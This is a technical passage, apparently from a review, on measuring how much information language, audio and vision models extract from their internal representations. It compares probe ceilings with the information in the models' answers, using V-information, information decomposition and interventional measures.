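For BERT's syntax trees, the ceiling of 28.0 bits for a single head doesn't apply to the whole model, because several heads may divide the parsing among them and later layers can also read R. This may not matter much here, since no combination of components can extract more than the mutual information. If the estimate of 31.2 bits is about right, the rest of the model could add only about three bits to what one ideal head could get. It matters far more for an attribute like the matching flips, where the whole model could extract all of the information even though a single head could extract none.

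The obvious fix is to make V as large as the part of the model we care about. Choi and colleagues do this by retraining the later layers. The resulting family includes what those layers compute with their original weights, so the bound covers everything downstream of R. On word identification, a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units gave estimates between those from the linear probe and those from retraining. The estimates from retraining fell steeply near the top of the network, where few layers were left to retrain.

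As the family V grows to include more layers, the ceiling becomes less informative about the model. A stack of many layers can compute almost anything about a sentence, so its V-information approaches the mutual information, which is the same for any network that gives different sentences different representations. A larger family is also harder to search. Pimentel and colleagues warn that for a V the size of BERT, the error from failing to find the best member would probably exceed the effect of restricting the probe to V, making the measurement vacuous. A ceiling for one head is tighter and easier to estimate but covers only that head, while a ceiling for all the remaining layers covers the model but may far exceed what it extracts.

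Enlarging the family V can raise or lower the V-information. Xu and colleagues show that a larger V can only lower H_V(A | R), but it can lower H_V(A) as well. For an attribute with a few values, H_V(A) is the entropy of the labels in nearly any family, so a larger V gives a higher upper bound. In the tree experiments, the baseline probe also improves with size, because a stronger parser learns more from word positions alone. If the baseline improves more than the probe on R does, the V-information falls.

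### One set of weights has to serve many attributes

A probe trained for one attribute can use all its weights to extract it, whereas a model component has to use one set of weights for everything it does. Researchers don't seem to have published an analysis of how this difference affects the bound on what probes measure, so the following argument relies on arithmetic done here.

Let x and y be two independent fair bits, now written −1 and +1. A component reads both and outputs only the sign of a weighted sum, sign(ax + by), where a sum of zero counts as positive. A probe for x can set a = 1 and b = 0 and extract one bit. A probe for y can do the opposite and also extract one bit. The two ceilings add up to 2 bits. The component has to choose:

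| Weights | Bits about x | Bits about y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a larger than b in size | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b larger than a in size | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| equal in size, not zero | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

No other weights do better. The output has only two values, so it carries at most one bit about the pair, and when x and y are independent, the information it carries about each can't add up to more than the information it carries about both. So although each ceiling is valid on its own, no weights can reach both at once. A researcher who measured the two gaps between extractable and extracted information separately would find that they add up to at least one bit, even if training had found the best possible weights.

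How much this matters in a transformer is an open question. An attention head outputs a vector of dozens of numbers, so it is far less constrained than a component with a single sign. Its attention weights are more constrained than its output because they must sum to one. A head that gives 0.9 of a pronoun's attention to its syntactic parent has only 0.1 left for the noun the pronoun refers to. A single head therefore can't reach the ceilings for both syntax and reference when the two relations point to different words.

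One way to avoid the problem is to probe for the attributes jointly. In the example, a probe for the pair (x, y) has a ceiling of one bit, which is correct. But this requires a list of everything the component does, and nobody has such a list for a real attention head.

Another way is to restrict V to weights near the trained ones. The bound stays valid as long as V includes the trained weights. If V includes nothing else, the gap is zero, and as V expands, the ceiling rises towards the usual one. Ordinary distance between weights is a poor measure of "near", because doubling every entry of K and halving every entry of Q moves a head's weights a long way without changing what it computes. It would make more sense to admit only weights that leave the model's performance on its own task almost intact. In the example, suppose the rest of the model needs at least 0.9 bits about x. Then a must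 be larger than b in magnitude, and the ceiling for y falls from one bit to zero. The component extracts nothing about y, and it couldn't have extracted anything while still providing those 0.9 bits about x.

V-information can be negative in such a restricted family, because a small neighbourhood of the trained weights may contain no readout that ignores R. This doesn't affect the gap, which can be computed without the baseline.

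### Subnetwork probing

The nearest existing method is subnetwork probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) introduced in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*. The probe keeps the trained weights fixed and can only switch some of them off. It multiplies each weight φ_i by a mask Z_i between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the masks to predict the attribute while penalizing the number of nonzero masks.

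A mask that can only be on or off has no gradient, so training uses a smoothed version, which *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes in full. At each step, the method draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each weight, from a distribution with a trainable parameter for that weight. The method then rescales the number to the range −0.1 to 1.1 and clips it to between 0 and 1. Draws below 1/12 therefore switch the weight off, draws above 11/12 leave it fully on, and draws in between provide a gradient. After training, a threshold sets every mask to 0 or 1.

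Cao and colleagues designed the method to keep probes simple, not to find an upper bound. They measure a probe's complexity as the number of bits needed to transmit its parameters, and compare its accuracy with that of a small neural network of equal complexity. They also want a probe to do well on the trained model and badly on one whose weights they have reset.

The method searches a family of networks that includes the trained one, as an upper bound requires, because masking no weights leaves the trained network unchanged. But the penalty favors sparse networks over the most informative one, so a researcher who wants an upper bound would have to set it to zero. To bound what the model extracts from a particular R, she would also have to mask only weights that come after R.

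Switching weights off can still take the network far from the trained model. Suppose training has given the sign component the weights a = 2 and b = 1, so that its output reveals x and nothing about y. A mask that switches off a makes the output match y perfectly. The subnetwork ceiling for y is therefore one bit, the same as for an ordinary probe, and the conflict between x and y remains hidden. If training had set b to exactly zero, no mask could recover y, and the ceiling would be zero. The method can thus distinguish a connection that exists but is overridden from one that is missing, which an ordinary probe can't do. To account for shared capacity, it would also have to require that the masked network still perform the model's own task.

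### The bound applies to the data it came from

Every quantity in the proof is an average over the probing dataset. On other data, the best function in V may differ, and the upper bound may be higher or lower.

The ceiling a probe finds limits what a model can extract on the probing dataset, but it may not hold on other data. Suppose R contains two reports of a fair yes/no attribute. In the probing dataset, the first report is right nine times in ten and the second is no better than a coin toss, so a linear probe finds a ceiling of 0.531 bits. In the text the model processes in use, the first report is uninformative and the second is right 99 times in 100. A model that reads the second report extracts 0.919 bits there, which exceeds the ceiling. On the probing data, the same readout would score −2.33 bits, because it would still treat the second report as 99% reliable.

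The choice of examples affects real probes as well. Choi and colleagues varied how many recordings a word needed to be included in their task. The linear probe's middle-layer peak appeared with a low threshold, which let in many rare words, and gradually disappeared as they raised it. The estimates from retraining the later layers stayed at roughly the same share of the labels' entropy throughout. In that experiment, the ceiling for the small family was more sensitive to the selection of data than the ceiling from retraining.

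The 28.0-bit ceiling for English syntax applies to a treebank of web text with Universal Dependencies annotation. Pimentel and colleagues note that another annotation scheme might give different results. A new scheme would change the attribute being measured, so its ceiling would not be a second estimate of the same quantity. The figure also does not limit how much syntax the same model could extract from legal contracts or transcribed speech, where sentences differ in length and in how predictable their structure is.

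## What would it mean to say that a model extracts so many bits?

The gap is undefined until we say what counts as extraction. There are at least four ways to measure how much information about A a model extracts with its current weights, and their results can differ by several bits even for a single yes/no attribute. Some require only the model's answers or its trained weights, while others require recordings of R alongside the answers, or an experiment on R.

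### Scoring the readout and the answers

The most direct definition treats the model's trained weights as a probe and scores them in the same way:

own-readout information = H_V(A) − L(f₀)

As before, L(f₀) is the average surprisal of the component's trained function together with its decoding rule. For grammatical number, the rule might compare the probabilities that the output layer gives to "is" and "are". Because the rule fixes in advance what each output means, the score can be zero or negative if the model uses A to produce a different kind of output, even though that output depends entirely on A.

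Output information avoids such a rule. It is the mutual information between the attribute and the model's answer:

I(A; Y) = Σ p(a, y) log₂ [ p(a, y) / (p(a) p(y)) ]

This definition needs only labels and answers, and it counts any dependable relation between them. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) adopt the definition in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, a preprint on models that fail to repeat a value from earlier in the prompt. They call I(A; Y) the used information and I(A; R) the available information. Because the answer depends on A only through R, the data-processing inequality keeps the ratio of used to available information between 0 and 1.

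That guarantee no longer holds if the ceiling is V-information. Suppose R is a single number that takes the values −10, −1, 1 and 10 equally often. A is "yes" nine times in ten when R is positive and one time in ten when R is negative. A model that answers "yes" whenever R is positive has 0.531 bits of output information. A linear probe has to be more confident at 10 than at 1, although A is no more certain there, so even the best linear probe extracts only 0.33 bits. Subtracting the model's output information from the probe's 0.33 bits would give a gap of −0.2 bits for a model that only checks the sign of R. To rule this out, V must also contain every predictor that assigns probabilities to A using only the model's decision.

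### Why neuroscientists wanted another measure

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with recordings from brains. Many studies measure how much a neuron's activity reveals about a stimulus, and many others how well it predicts the animal's choice. A neuron's activity can do both without helping the animal use the stimulus. For example, it might vary with both the stimulus and the animal's attention, when only the attention affects the choice.

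*Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant* (Pica, Piasini and colleagues, 2017) was motivated by a dispute over whether the brain uses the precise timing of spikes. The millisecond timing of a neuron's spikes carries information about the stimulus that the firing rate lacks. But downstream neurons may have no clock to measure that timing against, in which case only the experimenter can use the information.

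An earlier proposal was to decode the stimulus from the neurons on every trial and check whether the animal does better when the decoding is correct. The result depends on the experimenter's decoder, which may work differently from the brain's. Pica and colleagues wanted a measure in bits that needs no decoder. They define intersection information as the part of the information R carries about A that is also present in the choice Y.

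### Splitting information into parts

They start from partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, explain the idea with two letters. If one letter contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, neither is useful alone, so the information is synergistic. If both letters contain the same plain message, the information is shared. Mutual information can't separate these two effects when both are present.

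With A and R as the sources and Y as the target, the decomposition has four parts:

I(A; Y) = shared + unique to A

I(R; Y) = shared + unique to R

I(A, R; Y) = shared + unique to A + unique to R + synergy

In a brain recording, the part unique to A is stimulus information that affects the choice but is missing from the recorded neurons. The part unique to R might reflect the animal's attention or its habit of turning left.

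We can compute the left-hand sides from data, but three equations don't determine four unknowns, so the method needs a further definition. Pica and colleagues use one that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2014. It considers every joint distribution q that preserves how A relates to Y and how R relates to Y, but may change how A relates to R:

shared(Y: A, R) = max over q of [ I_q(A; R) − I_q(A; R | Y) ]

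The maximum occurs at the q for which A and R together reveal the least about Y. Any further information they give about Y in the real data counts as synergy. The optimisation problem is convex, so gradient descent can find the maximum.

Suppose A and R are independent, each is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and Y is "yes" exactly when both are "yes". A and R each give 0.31 bits about Y alone, and 0.81 bits together. One permitted q makes A and R always equal, so under it the two together give only 0.31 bits. The shared part is therefore 0.31 bits, the unique parts are zero, and the synergy is the remaining 0.5 bits.

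This example also shows why the shared part alone won't do. R is independent of A, so it can't be passing on anything about A, yet the two share 0.31 bits about the answer. Pica and colleagues therefore run the decomposition a second time with A as the target, and take the smaller result:

I_II(A; R; Y) = min{ shared(Y: A, R), shared(A: R, Y) }

In the example, the second term is zero because it can't exceed I(A; R). In general, intersection information can't exceed I(A; R), I(R; Y) or I(A; Y).

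### What the recordings showed

Pica and colleagues applied the measure to two sets of recordings. In the first, rats told textures apart with their whiskers while experimenters recorded 299 neurons in the part of the cortex that handles touch. The rats were right 76.9% of the time. The analysis depended on their errors, because if an animal is always right, its choice can't be separated from the stimulus. In the second set, mice turned in a virtual environment to report whether a sound came from the left or the right. Experimenters recorded 329 neurons in the auditory cortex and 384 in the posterior parietal cortex, an area that links the senses to movement.

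| Average, in thousandths of a bit | About the stimulus | About the choice | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats, spike timing | 9 | 16 | 7 |
| Rats, firing rate | 8.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Mice, auditory cortex | 10 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Mice, parietal cortex | 5 | 6.4 | 3.6 |

In the rats, timing and rate carried about the same amount of information about the texture. But about 80% of the texture information in the timing was also reflected in the rats' choices, compared with about 30% for the rate. Measuring only the stimulus information would have missed this difference.

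The evidence from the mice is weaker. Pica and colleagues report a significant difference in intersection information between the two areas (p < 10⁻⁶), but their figures are 2.3 ± 0.8 and 3.6 ± 0.8. If these margins are standard errors, as the tests on the other mouse figures suggest, a difference of 1.3 is unremarkable.

Pica and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure can't distinguish neurons that pass information on from neurons whose activity merely correlates with theirs. They suggest combining the measure with direct interventions on neural activity.

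### What it adds for a language model

If R is an entire layer, at every position that later layers read, intersection information equals output information. The answer then depends on A only through R, so once R is known, A provides no further information about Y. In any decomposition whose parts can't be negative, the part unique to A and the synergy must therefore both be zero, so all of I(A; Y) is in the shared part. The same argument works with A as the target.

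The measure adds something only when R is part of the model, such as the output of one attention head, and information about A can reach the answer without passing through R. Brain recordings always meet this condition because they capture only a small fraction of the neurons.

The measure is also hard to apply to a head in practice, because Pica and colleagues need R to take few enough values that they can estimate how often each combination of A, R and Y occurs. A vector of dozens or thousands of numbers has far too many possible values for that. A researcher would have to summarise the vector first, perhaps with a probe's prediction, and the result would again depend on a decoder.

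### The dispute over decompositions

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and find no consensus on the best. Much of the argument concerns the two-bit copy, in which the sources are two independent fair bits and the target is the pair. Williams and Beer's original measure gives one bit of shared information, although the sources have nothing in common. This is because the measure depends on how much each source reveals about each value of the target, not on whether the sources reveal the same thing. Bertschinger and colleagues' definition gives zero shared information.

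The choice can change intersection information by a full bit. Suppose A consists of two fair bits, a₁ and a₂, and n is an unrelated fair bit. A head's output, R, contains a₁ and n. The model's answer, Y, contains n and a₂, which reached it by another route. Any two of A, R and Y have one bit in common, but it is a different bit for each pair, so the head passes nothing about A to the answer. Intersection information is zero under Bertschinger and colleagues' definition and one bit under Williams and Beer's.

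Zero is clearly the better answer here, but no definition has every property one might want. In the preprint *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove that three properties of ordinary information can't all carry over to a decomposition. The first two are that no part is negative and that relabelling a variable's values changes nothing. The third is the chain rule, by which the information shared about a pair of targets equals what is shared about the first plus what is shared about the second once the first is known.

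Bertschinger and colleagues' definition never gives negative parts, and relabelling doesn't affect it because it depends only on probabilities. It must therefore break the chain rule, by Matthias and colleagues' theorem. So a researcher who measured intersection information for each link of a syntax tree couldn't assume that the values add up to the value for the whole tree.

The problems get worse with three or more sources, which a researcher would need to divide the extracted bits among several heads. The preprint *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) repeats an earlier example with two independent fair bits and a third that records whether they differ. If the target is all three bits, the total information is two bits, but the standard rules produce three separate parts of one bit each. Another preprint, *Multivariate Partial Information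 Decomposition* (2025), constructs two systems with identical parts and different totals. Pica and colleagues' measure avoids these problems because it never uses more than two sources at a time.

### When two attributes always agree

Suppose that in every sentence of a dataset the subject is also the noun nearest to the verb. Let A be the number of the subject and B the number of the nearest noun. R has one coordinate for each, and the two coordinates always agree. The table gives the answers of three possible models, with 0 for singular and 1 for plural:

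| A's coordinate | B's coordinate | Occurs in the data? | Model that reads A | Model that reads B | Model that guesses if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 |

No amount of observation can tell the three models apart, because they differ only in situations that never occur in the data. In all three, A and Y share one bit, and the intersection information for A's coordinate alone is also one bit, even in the model that never reads that coordinate. Conditioning on B doesn't distinguish them either. Once B is known, A adds no information about Y, so I(A; Y | B) is zero even in the model that reads only A.

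In *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, Ay and Polani (2006; journal version 2008) use examples of this kind to argue that information flow has to be defined through interventions. They compare the problem to tracking water in a river by adding a dye that doesn't occur there naturally. Their formula replaces the probability of Y after observing a value with the probability of Y after setting that value, written p(y | do(a)). If we set A's coordinate at random while holding B's fixed, the flow is 1 bit for the model that reads A, 0 bits for the model that reads B, and 0.31 bits for the model that guesses.

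Interventional information applies this idea to a representation. The experimenter draws a value of A at random, without regard to the text, writes it into R in place of the value already there, and records the answer. Repeating this for other values with the same text gives the mutual information between the written value and the answer, which the experimenter then averages over texts:

I_do(A → Y) = Σ p(c) p(a) p(y | do(a), c) log₂ [ p(y | do(a), c) / Σ_a′ p(a′) p(y | do(a′), c) ]

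The outer sum runs over c, a and y, where c is the rest of the input. The formula assumes that the experimenter can change A in R without changing anything else, which is hard in practice.

### When the context reverses the answer

Now suppose the prompt contains one of two questions, chosen at random, "Is the subject singular?" or "Is the subject plural?", and the model always answers correctly. If C is the question, the answer is A XOR C. Changing either the number or the question flips the answer, and changing both leaves it the same.

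Across the whole dataset, "yes" is equally common for singular and plural subjects, so I(A; Y) is zero, and intersection information must be zero too. Yet changing the subject's number always flips the answer. Interventional information is one bit because it is calculated by varying A while holding the question fixed. If the experimenter pooled the answers to both questions before calculating it, it would also be zero.

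Here, observation would be enough for someone who knew which context mattered, since I(A; Y | C) is also one bit. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) proves a general version of this. It measures the strength of a causal link by cutting the link, giving the receiving end a random value drawn from A's overall distribution, and taking the divergence between the original distribution of the variables and the new one. If A is independent of the other causes of Y, this strength equals the mutual information between A and Y given those causes.

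Janzing and colleagues object to Ay and Polani's information flow because holding one variable fixed can also fix another. If A is a copy of C, setting C leaves A with only one possible value, so the flow from A to Y is zero even if Y is A XOR C. Interventional information avoids this because the experimenter draws A independently of the context.

The two approaches can still give different numbers. For the model that guesses when its coordinates differ, the link from A's coordinate has a strength of 0.42 bits under Janzing and colleagues' definition, but the flow is 0.31 bits. Their formula averages over the combinations that occur naturally, whereas the flow also includes the mismatches that the experimenter creates. Janzing and colleagues write that the right choice of measure may depend on its purpose.

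Both causal measures can also give zero for information the model does use. Janzing and colleagues describe a sender that transmits several copies of one bit and a receiver that takes the majority value. With three copies, cutting any single link changes nothing, so each link has a strength of zero, but the three together have a strength of one bit. Similarly, if R holds A in three places and later layers take the majority, an experimenter has to overwrite at least two of them to see any effect.

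### When the answer is always wrong

Finally, suppose a model always gives the wrong answer to a balanced yes/no question, as it may when following an instruction to deceive. Its accuracy is zero, but its output information is one bit, because anyone who knows the pattern can recover A from the answer. The model can't be wrong every time unless it has information about the right answer. Yetman makes a similar point about a traveller who holds a map the wrong way round and so reliably gets lost, but is still using the map to choose the route.

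Own-readout information scores the model's answers as given. If the model assigns 99% to the wrong answer, the score is 1 − log₂(100) = −5.64 bits. If the rule for reading the output may swap "yes" and "no", the score rises to 0.99 bits. A researcher must therefore decide beforehand whether to allow the swap.

For models that give their answers with 99% confidence, the four definitions compare as follows. The experimenter writes only to the encoding of A, and R is the whole layer.

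| Case | Own-readout | Output | Intersection | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B always agree, and the model reads only B | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The answer is A XOR C | −2.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The answer is always the opposite of A | −5.64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(To match the other three definitions, the figures for output, intersection and interventional information treat the more probable answer as Y.)

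### Subtracting from the ceiling

Interventional information seems closest to what people mean by use, but it can exceed the ceiling. If the answer copies the earlier report, which is right nine times in ten and has a ceiling of 0.531 bits, an experimenter who sets the report controls the answer completely. Interventional information is then one bit, and the gap is −0.469 bits. The gap is negative because the experiment measures how much the answer depends on the report, while the ceiling measures how much the report reveals about A.

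She can correct for this by reproducing the report's natural errors. On each trial, she draws a value of A and writes a report that is wrong one time in ten. She then calculates the mutual information between A and the answer across trials. The result is 0.531 bits, and the gap is zero. In general, V must also be large enough to include the route from R to the answer and to use whatever context the experimenter holds fixed.

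The sum of causal strengths across components also can't serve as a measure of extracted information, because it can exceed the attribute's entropy, which is the most anyone could extract. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, one fair bit feeds n components that each copy it, and the links have a combined strength of n bits even though the attribute has only one bit of entropy.

| Definition | What it needs | What it can miss or miscount | Can we subtract it from V-information? |
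|---|---|---|---|
| Own-readout information | The trained weights, labels, and a rule linking outputs to values of A | Misses use of A that the rule doesn't anticipate, and credits A when the model reads a correlated attribute | Yes, if the readout and its rule belong to V and both scores use the same data |
| Output information | Labels and answers | Misses use that reverses with context, and credits A when the model reads a correlated attribute | Only if V includes the route from R to the answer and any way of reading A from it |
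| Intersection information | Joint records of A, R and Y, a simple enough R, and a choice of decomposition | Has the same blind spots as output information, and depends on the decomposition | Only under the same condition as output information |
| Interventional information | A way to write A into R while holding the rest of the input fixed | Misses use of A if spare copies remain unchanged, and may count effects of combinations that never occur naturally | Not directly; the written values must reproduce the natural errors, and V must cover the route to the answer and the fixed context |

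## Does a probe that beats the model's answer reveal unused information?

The most common evidence for a large gap is a probe that recovers the right answer from a model's activations when the model itself answers wrongly. Researchers have found this in work on language, speech and images, and often conclude that the model has the information but doesn't use it. That conclusion requires measuring the model's output as carefully as its activations. Many of these studies measure the output less carefully, or give the probe help that the model doesn't get.

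### A value the model fails to repeat

Karim and colleagues tested whether small language models can repeat a value from earlier in the prompt. For example, a prompt might set KEY1 to "apple" and, after some filler, set KEY2 to "banana". More filler follows, and then the model has to give the value of KEY1. The filler repeats "banana" a dozen times to make that wrong answer more likely. The values come from a list of about 50 one-token words, so a random guess is right about 2% of the time.

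Qwen2.5-3B ranked the right word highest on the list in 25.5% of 800 trials when each stretch of filler was 256 tokens long. Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe on half of the trials to predict the right word from the final layer's vector at the last position. They then tested it on the trials in the other half where the model had answered with a wrong word from the list, and the probe was right on 73.9% of them. A probe on a middle layer was right on 8.3%, so most of this information reaches the last position in the second half of the network.

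This probe comes close to satisfying the architectural bottleneck principle, because the output layer also reads the final vector linearly. Only the output layer reads that vector before the model answers, so the most information it can extract is also the most that everything downstream of R can extract.

To turn accuracies into information, Karim and colleagues use Fano's inequality. If A is equally likely to take any of M values, and an answer Y is wrong with probability ε, then

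I(A; Y) ≥ log M − h(ε) − ε log(M − 1)

Here h(ε) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability ε. The formula starts from the full uncertainty, log M, and subtracts the most that someone who has seen the answer could still need to learn. That person has to find out whether the answer is wrong, which takes at most h(ε), and if it is, which of the other M − 1 values is right. With M = 50 and natural logarithms, the calculation is:

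| | ε | log M | h(ε) | ε log(M − 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers, all trials | 0.745 | 3.912 | 0.568 | 2.899 | 0.445 nats (0.64 bits) |
| Probe, wrong-choice trials | 0.261 | 3.912 | 0.574 | 1.016 | 2.322 nats (3.35 bits) |

Karim and colleagues report these results as 0.45 and 2.32 nats. Dividing the first by the second would suggest that the model uses about a fifth of the available information.

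### Why the two figures don't give the gap

Fano's inequality gives only a minimum for the information extracted. Underestimating the probe's information can only make the gap look too small, but underestimating the model's can make it look too large, and the model's answers may carry more than 0.64 bits. For example, if a model always gave the word that follows the right one on the list, the minimum would be almost zero, although its answers would carry all 5.64 bits. Because both figures are minimums, neither their ratio nor their difference puts a limit on the gap.

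Karim and colleagues prove that the bound is exact only if the error rate is the same for every answer and all the wrong values are equally likely. The bound may be nearly exact here. If the model outputs "banana" because the filler repeats it, the answer reveals very little about whether the right word was "apple" or "peach".

A researcher could check this by tabulating how often each correct value occurs with each answer and calculating the output information from the table. With 50 values the table has 2,500 cells, so 800 trials are far too few. Even if the answers were evenly spread and unrelated to the correct values, the estimate would be about 1.9 bits instead of zero, because chance pairings in a mostly empty table look like a relationship. With 40,000 trials this error would shrink to about 0.04 bits. Karim and colleagues ran 48,000 prompts across 60 conditions for this part of their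 study, so running 40,000 trials in a single condition is feasible.

The probe's figure also covers only trials that the model got wrong, a problem they acknowledge by calling the figure a proxy. Suppose R contains two independent reports of a yes/no attribute, each right nine times in ten. The model reads one and the probe reads the other, so each gets 0.531 bits. Each is then right on 90% of the trials that the other gets wrong. But the two reports together carry 0.742 bits, so the model leaves only 0.211 bits unused.

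With two possible answers, selecting the errors can even produce the whole effect. A probe trained only on the model's errors could read the model's answer from R and reverse it. Even if R contained nothing else about A, the probe would always be right. Karim and colleagues avoid this because they train on all trials and use 50 possible values.

Their results with 512 tokens of filler allow a sounder calculation. The model was never right in this condition, and it chose a wrong word from the list in 97% of trials, so restricting the test to those trials excludes only 3% of them. The probe was right on 39% of the trials tested. Even if it failed on all the others, it was right on 37.8% of all trials, which implies at least 1.19 bits. Sampling error could lower this to about one bit. If the model's errors follow no pattern, its answers carry only about 0.03 bits, because each one rules out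 a single word. The gap is therefore probably at least a bit in this condition. With the shorter filler, the same calculation gives at least 1.20 bits for the probe, compared with 0.64 for the model.

However, the probe may be finding the right word from how often each word occurs. The wrong word appears many times in these prompts and the right word only once, so a probe could tell them apart even if the vector doesn't record which key the right word belongs to. The size of the gap also depends on the model. Gemma-2-2B, an even smaller model, answered 99.5% of the shorter prompts correctly.

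### How something was said

Audio-language models turn a recording into vectors that a language model takes as input along with the text. In the preprint *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) tested four of these models on recordings of speakers saying the same words either as a question or a statement, or with one of four emotions. The words alone don't give the answer, so the model has to use the voice.

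Peng and Nuchged measured how much the models use the way words are said by giving them three kinds of input: the transcript alone, the recording, and the transcript with a written note of how the words were said. They placed the score for the recording on a scale from 0% (no better than the transcript alone) to 100% (as good as the transcript with the note). They also applied each model's own output layer to its intermediate vectors, and could decode the category from them in eight of the eleven combinations of model and dataset. In seven of those eight, the model still scored well below what it achieved with the note.

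They also measured V-information with linear probes, which makes this one of the few studies with a ceiling in bits. These are five of the eight cases:

| Model | Task | V-information, bits | Maximum, bits | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | emotion | 1.75 ± 0.08 | 2 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | emotion | 1.56 ± 0.06 | 2 | 48% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | intonation | 0.41 ± 0.19 | 1 | 31% |
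| Audio-Flamingo-3 | intonation | 0.23 ± 0.28 | 1 | 30% |
| DeSTA2.5 | intonation | 1.00 | 1 | 0% |

Where the models represented emotion well, the probes extracted 1.49 to 1.75 of the 2 bits. For intonation, they extracted only 0.23 to 0.41 of one bit from three of the four models, and the interval for Audio-Flamingo-3 includes zero. Peng and Nuchged still count these three as cases of underuse because the output layer ranks questions above statements fairly reliably. But the models may have little information about intonation to use. The probes may also have had too few examples, since the intonation dataset has only 430 recordings.

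The percentages can't be subtracted from the bits. For intonation, they measure the share of questions that the model recognises as questions, so a model that called every recording a question would score 100% even though its answers carried no information about intonation. The score with the written note isn't the right ceiling either, because the note always gives the correct label and a recording can be ambiguous. A model could use everything in the voice and still score lower. Peng and Nuchged add that a model which gives less weight to voices than to written words would produce the same pattern.

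DeSTA2.5 is the clearest case. It answered "statement" for every recording, so its answers carried zero bits about whether a recording was a question or a statement. The linear probe separated the two perfectly on recordings it hadn't trained on. For these recordings, the gap between the information the probe could extract and the information in the model's answers is therefore one full bit.

For Audio-Flamingo-3 on a second emotion dataset, the probe extracted 1.55 bits about the emotion, and the model correctly identified an average of 57% of the recordings of each emotion. If the four emotions are equally common, Fano's inequality implies that the model's answers carry at least 0.33 bits about the emotion. Estimating this information directly would be easy here, because a table of four emotions against four answers has only 16 cells and the dataset has about 10,000 recordings.

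Peng and Nuchged also edited the vectors by adding multiples of the average difference between two categories at the position where the model answers. In all 18 combinations they tested, this moved the answer probabilities in the expected direction. The later layers therefore respond to this part of the vector, so the probe is unlikely to be reading something they completely ignore. But edits strong enough to recover every example of one category also changed the model's label for some examples of the other. The edits pushed the model towards one answer without restoring its ability to tell the categories apart, and they don't measure how much information the model extracts without them.

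### When the probe knows where to look

Vision-language models show a similar pattern. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports that they fail at simple visual tasks such as counting the points where two lines cross. Yet linear probes on the image encoders of two small models score at least 99.47% on that task and on one about a pair of circles, both before and after the encoder's vectors are converted into input for the language model. The failure must therefore arise after that conversion. The preprint *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to probes on the language model's output vectors.

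One explanation is that the models depend on having words for what they see. The preprint *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that they do substantially better on things that have names than on things that don't, even when probes find enough information about both. Difficulty detecting the unnamed things would therefore not explain the gap.

In the preprint *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimate how many model errors come from failing to use visual information. They asked two models about the color, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 photographs. When a model was wrong, they checked whether a probe found evidence for the right answer in the model's vectors for the image. The probe found such evidence for 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

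A probe can miss evidence or report it where there is none, so Veikherman and colleagues derive bounds. Let μ be the share of errors in which the evidence was present. Let m be the share in which the probe finds no evidence, and m₋ the same share after the experimenters make the evidence harder to see, for example by blurring the object. Then

μ ≥ 1 − m / m₋

The bound assumes that the probe fails at least as often on images with no evidence as on the altered images, which may still contain some. Under that assumption, at most m / m₋ of the errors occur without evidence, so at least 1 − m / m₋ occur with evidence present. For LLaVA, m is 15.6% and the published lower bound is 77.5%, which implies an m₋ of about 69%. For Qwen, the lower bound is 61.0%.

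This assumption could fail when an object's identity indicates its color. If the vectors show that the object is a banana, a probe may output yellow even when they contain nothing about its color. Blurring the photograph can also hide that the object is a banana, so the probe would find no evidence more often than when only the color is missing. Then both m₋ and the bound would be too high.

The probe also receives a box marking the object, whereas the model has to find the object itself, so some of the model's errors may be failures to locate it. Veikherman and colleagues count these as failures to use information, which is reasonable for their purpose. But a probe that is told where to look may be able to extract more than any part of the model could. In a further test, the researchers increased the model's attention to the object. This corrected errors twice as often when the probe had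 found evidence as when it hadn't, which suggests that the probe detects something the model can use.

A second preprint on audio, *Beyond the Transcript* by Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), gives its probes similar help. In a task comparing the pitch of two segments, the probe received the boundaries between them. On the fourth layer of Gemma-4 12B, the probe was right 97.9% of the time, while the model's answers were right 49.4%, no better than chance.

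Peng and colleagues then tested whether the model could do better without the help. They trained small additions to the weights of some layers, using recordings that don't appear in the benchmarks. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, accuracy on tasks about patterns within a recording, such as stress and pitch, rose from 34.0% to 78.4%. This is strong evidence that the same architecture can extract much more with different weights. Across the 11 tasks with probes, the accuracy of answers rose by about 27 points in both models, while the accuracy of probes on the final layer rose by only 7 and 11 points. Most of the gain may therefore come from better use of existing information, although Peng and colleagues note that the comparison can't determine how much.

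### Recognising an answer and working one out

The comparison is less direct when the probe reads activations from a different situation than the one in which the model answered. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) studied factual questions, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then compared methods of ranking these answers, measuring how often each method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one.

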